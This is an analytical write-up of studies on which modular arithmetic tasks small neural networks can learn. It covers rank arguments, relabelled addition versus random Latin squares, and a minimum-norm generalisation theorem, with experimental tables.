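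So for p = 97, the targets for xy and x² + y² are spread evenly over 9,409 waves. With k = 6, the network has only seven of these waves, which hold 0.07% of the total energy. Its mean squared error over the whole table is at least 0.999, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. The network can't memorise the training set either, because seven coefficients can't fit thousands of examples.

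### 585 runs, all on tasks with one of the two forms

Kam and colleagues tested 39 tasks. Of these, 35 were linear, of the form mx + ny with m + n from 1 to 7. The others were xy, x² + y, x + y² and x² + y². Each network had 128 hidden units and a power k from 2 to 6, and trained on 40% of the table modulo 97.

The algebra predicted failure in 510 of the 585 runs, and all of them failed. It predicted success in the other 75, of which 74 succeeded. The exception was x + 5y with k = 6, which the network learned after longer training with a limit on the size of the gradients. The failures follow from the proof, and always predicting failure would have been right 87% of the time, which makes the 99.8% agreement less surprising. Beyond what the proof establishes, the runs show that training nearly always finds the solution if one exists.

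Kam and colleagues write that the 2024 hypothesis about learnable polynomials takes the same form as their criterion. But all 39 tasks have the additive or the multiplicative form, so the hypothesis classes them all as learnable. Of the 510 failures, 450 were on linear tasks, such as x + 2y with k = 2. The runs therefore provide no evidence about where the boundary between learnable and unlearnable polynomials lies for networks with one-hot inputs.

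For comparison, Kam and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with one-hot inputs on the same 39 tasks, and it memorised all of them. On the four non-linear tasks it showed clear grokking, generalising 3,700 to 7,500 steps after memorising. However, this network differs from the first in its activation function, outputs, loss and weight decay as well as its inputs, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

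### Learning the input code

In a further experiment, Kam and colleagues changed only the inputs, replacing the fixed points ω^x and ω^y with two trainable lists of 97 complex numbers, e1(x) and e2(y). These lists are a small lookup table in which each input has one number instead of one for every hidden unit.

The network now learned 38 of the 39 tasks, including x² + y², with every power and every seed. For k = 2, this works because the lists can store ω^(x²) and ω^(y²), and the middle term of the square is their product, ω^(x² + y²). This is the same substitution as in the cosine weights. The rest of the network can't produce the univariate parts without a lookup table.

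Learning the lists took longer for k = 6 than for k = 2. For k = 2, 90% of the solvable combinations of task and power had succeeded by about step 3,800, and for k = 6 by about step 7,900. But most runs showed no grokking, because accuracy on the training and unseen pairs rose together.

Only xy still failed, always. With adjustable lists, the output is

Σ_l c_l · e1(x)^l · e2(y)^(k−l),

which is a sum of k + 1 tables, each a function of x times a function of y. The smallest number of such tables that add up to a given table is its rank. The table with entries ω^(xy) has rank p, since any two of its rows are orthogonal. For p = 97, it needs 97 terms, and the network has at most seven.

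Kam and colleagues conclude that no encoding makes xy representable. This is true for encodings of the inputs, but they kept the output code fixed. Suppose the point for a non-zero answer q is χ(q) = e^(2πi·log q/(p−1)), with log the discrete logarithm, and χ(0) = 0. Then χ(xy) = χ(x)·χ(y) for all x and y, so the table has rank one. With k = 2, two hidden units are enough:

χ(xy) = ¼·(χ(x) + χ(y))² − ¼·(χ(x) − χ(y))².

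The same problem arises for (x + y)², whose target is ω^(x²)·ω^(2xy)·ω^(y²). The first and last factors only rescale rows and columns, so the rank is again 97. Recoding the inputs is therefore enough for sums of one-variable functions, but products and non-invertible outer functions also need a suitable output code, which the weights determine when the outputs are one-hot.

### Relabelled addition

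Gu and colleagues relabel a task's inputs and outputs without changing the network. They apply separate random permutations to the rows, columns and answers of the table for x + y modulo 97. The result is h(g1(x) + g2(y)), where g1, g2 and h are permutations of the 97 remainders, so it still has the additive form.

Its polynomial looks nothing like x + y. Even a single swap has a large effect. If we exchange the answers 0 and 1 and leave everything else alone, the outer function modulo p is

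h(s) = 1 + 2s + s² + s³ + … + s^(p−2).

Modulo 5, the polynomial 1 + 2s + s² + s³ swaps 0 and 1 and leaves 2, 3 and 4 unchanged. Substituting s = x + y and expanding gives ten terms. Modulo 97, applying the same swap to x + y gives a polynomial of degree 95 with 4,656 terms, up from two.

With random permutations, one of the polynomials of Gu and colleagues had 9,118 terms and degree 190. The other nine had the same degree and between 9,108 and 9,134 terms. These numbers are typical of Latin squares, which are tables in which each answer appears exactly once in every row and column. In the polynomial of a Latin square, no exponent exceeds p − 2, which leaves 96² = 9,216 possible terms modulo 97. If the coefficients were random, about 96 out of 97 would be non-zero, giving about 9,121 terms.

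As a control, Gu and colleagues built eight Latin squares from random matchings between rows and columns, one matching for each answer. The polynomials for these squares had 9,107 to 9,127 terms and degree 190. One also had 9,118 terms.

All networks were two-layer ReLU networks with 512 hidden units and trained on 30% of the table for 80,000 steps. Before the hidden layer, each input number selected one of 97 trainable vectors, with separate vectors for x and y. The results were:

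| Task | Runs | Median accuracy on unseen pairs | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled addition | 30 | 100% | 96.9–100% |
| Random Latin squares | 24 | 0.046% | 0–0.137% |

Even the best control run got only about nine of the 6,586 unseen pairs right, whereas random guessing would get about 68. Gu and colleagues explain that accuracy can fall below chance because a network is always wrong when it predicts an answer it has already seen in the same row or column of a Latin square.

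The polynomial x² + xy + y² fails despite having only three terms, so the number of terms is as poor a guide to difficulty as the degree.

Renaming permutes the rows, columns and answers of the addition table but preserves a relation between its cells. In the original table, any two rows and two columns cross in four cells, and the sums in three of them determine the fourth. So if two such rectangles have the same answers in three matching corners, they also agree in the fourth. This rule still holds after the renaming, but a random Latin square has no such rule.

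### Why the names don't matter

In the two-layer network with one-hot inputs, relabelling only reorders the weights. As with the cosine weights, a network for x + y becomes one for h(g1(x) + g2(y)) if we use a_k(g1(x)), b_k(g2(y)) and c_k(h⁻¹(q)) as its weights. Since g1, g2 and h are permutations, every old weight appears exactly once. The sum of the squared weights, which weight decay keeps small, therefore stays the same, as does the lead of the correct output at every cell. The networks of Gu and colleagues also have trainable input vectors, but relabelling still only permutes the rows of the two lists of vectors and of the output weights.

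The symmetry extends to training. If the initial weights are independent draws from the same distribution, the permuted starting point is as likely as the original, and gradient descent preserves the permutation at every step. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* states this for renamed outputs. *Functional Compression as Occam's Razor* (2025) uses the same equivalence for a different model, where independently relabeling the rows, columns and answers of a Latin square doesn't change the training objective.

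The training times of Gu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their networks generalised after 13,000 to 21,000 steps. The random seed for training accounted for about 93% of the variance in this time, and the choice of relabelling for about 7%. Relabelling should have some effect because all runs trained on the same cells, which correspond to different sums after each relabelling.

The symmetry also affects how to read Kam and colleagues' ReLU comparison. Of their 35 linear tasks, 21 contain both variables, and all 21 are relabellings of x + y. With separate one-hot inputs, these are the same task for the network, so differences in their results can come only from the random initialization and the choice of training examples.

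### A theorem about the smallest networks

The 30 successful runs don't rule out other networks that fit the same training examples but fail elsewhere. Gu and colleagues therefore study all networks with the smallest possible sum of squared weights for which the correct output exceeds every other output by at least 1 on each training example. They call these networks minimum-norm endpoints, because theory suggests that long training with weight decay tends towards them. Several such networks may exist for the same training set.

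Their theorem for x + y applies when any fixed positive share of the table's cells, chosen at random, is used for training. As the modulus grows, even the worst minimum-norm network's accuracy on the unseen cells approaches 100%, with probability tending to 1 over the choice of training cells. The same holds for every relabelling of x + y and, more generally, for the table of any finite commutative group, including multiplication of the non-zero remainders modulo a prime.

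The proof has three main steps:

1. **A cheap network for the whole table.** Gu and colleagues construct a ReLU network from cosines with about log p frequencies, in which the correct output leads every other by between 1 and 9. Its weights are small, so the minimum-norm networks must have small weights too.
2. **A comparison.** Suppose that a minimum-norm network F is wrong on a fixed share of the table. Let F* be the cheap network and take D = 9F − F*. On the training cells, the correct output of D is at least as large as every other. Wherever F is wrong, some wrong output of D leads the correct one by at least 1. D still has fairly small weights.
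3. **Counting.** Networks with small weights can be wrong in this way on relatively few different sets of cells. One can list these sets, up to small differences, before choosing the training cells. The number of sets grows more slowly than e^(cp²) for every positive c. But the probability that a random training set almost entirely avoids one particular large set is at most e^(−cp²) for some fixed c. For large p, it therefore almost certainly avoids none of them, and D can't exist.

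Kernel methods, by contrast, can't adapt their features. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves a lower bound on the error of kernel methods that treat all names of inputs and outputs alike. These methods can't learn modular addition from less than a fixed fraction of the p² cells of the addition table, however large p is.

The theorem does not state how large the modulus must be for it to take effect. At p = 97, the formula for the efficient network requires 60 frequencies, although only 48 distinct ones exist. Experiments by Gu and colleagues do show a trend consistent with the theorem. Their networks needed 33% of the addition table at modulus 47 for all five random seeds to reach exactly 100% accuracy, 25% at 79, 23% at 113 and 20% at 211.

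The theorem also depends on a random choice of training cells, and its proof covers only networks with one hidden layer. The theorem describes the networks with the smallest weights but does not prove that gradient descent reaches them.

### Why a typical Latin square is out of reach

Gu and colleagues prove a result about random Latin squares that applies to every learning method. Let N = p² be the number of cells, α the share of them in the training set, and t the required accuracy on the rest.

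- The training answers can take at most p^(αN) different combinations. For each one, the method produces a single completed table.
- A true table on which this prediction reaches accuracy t may differ from it in at most (1 − t)(1 − α)N cells. There are at most 2^N · p^((1 − t)(1 − α)N) such tables.
- There are at least (p/e²)^N Latin squares.

Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives an upper limit on the probability of success:

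(2e²)^N · p^(−t(1 − α)N).

For p = 97 and training on 30% of the table, the probability of reaching 90% accuracy on the unseen cells is below 10^(−770). For 80% accuracy, the upper bound on the probability is above 1 and therefore uninformative, although the control runs scored far below 80%.

This limit does not apply to relabelled addition because so few Latin squares have that form. There are more than 10^10,000 Latin squares of size 97 × 97, but only about 10^450 of them are relabellings of x + y modulo 97.

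### Tables between addition and randomness

Gu and colleagues also trained networks on Latin squares with 64 rows, where more kinds of structure are possible than for a prime. With about 30% of each table and six runs per type, they found:

| Table | Median accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Six binary digits, each added modulo 2 | 100% |
| Addition modulo 64 | 94.9% |
| Two numbers, each added modulo 8 | 94.1% |
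| Combining symmetries of a regular 32-gon | 87.0% |
| One number added modulo 8, another from a random 8 × 8 Latin square | 23.1% |

Only the second table has the additive form modulo 64. The symmetries of the 32-gon don't form a commutative group, because the result of combining two symmetries can depend on their order. So the networks can learn structure that a single sum modulo the table's size doesn't capture.

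Low accuracy can also hide partial learning. In one type of table, each answer combined a binary digit, given by addition modulo 2, with a second part from a random 32 × 32 Latin square. The networks got only 0.3% of the full answers right, but 98% of the binary digits. For a prime modulus, a Latin square can't be split into smaller ones in this way.

### Polynomials that aren't Latin squares

The main theorem doesn't apply to x² + y² or (x + y)², because their tables aren't Latin squares. In both tables, row 0 contains only the values of y², so about half of the possible answers never appear in that row.

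The appendix, however, contains a criterion for any table. It requires a network for the whole table with small enough weights, in which the correct output's lead over the others stays between fixed limits. Gu and colleagues use it only for commutative groups, but we can also apply it to x² + y². The usual substitution in the first layer turns the small-weight network for x + y into one for x² + y², and the leads still lie between 1 and 9. No remainder has more than two square roots, so the proof's measure of weight size grows by a factor of at most √2, which the criterion allows. Adding the output weights for both roots should also work for (x + y)², provided the network for x + y uses somewhat more frequencies.

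This would still not prove the 2024 hypothesis, which concerns ordinary training at moduli such as 97, while the criterion describes minimum-norm networks as p grows. The criterion is also only a sufficient condition. Gu and colleagues conjecture that a Latin square can have this kind of guaranteed generalisation only if a network with fairly small weights computes nearly all of its table.

They also ran nine polynomial rules nine times each. Six generalised in every run, and three with cross terms never did. They report these results without formulas, so readers can't check which rules have the additive or multiplicative form. The counting bound concerns random Latin squares, not particular polynomials, so it leaves open whether training could succeed on x² + xy + y² or x³ + xy² + y.
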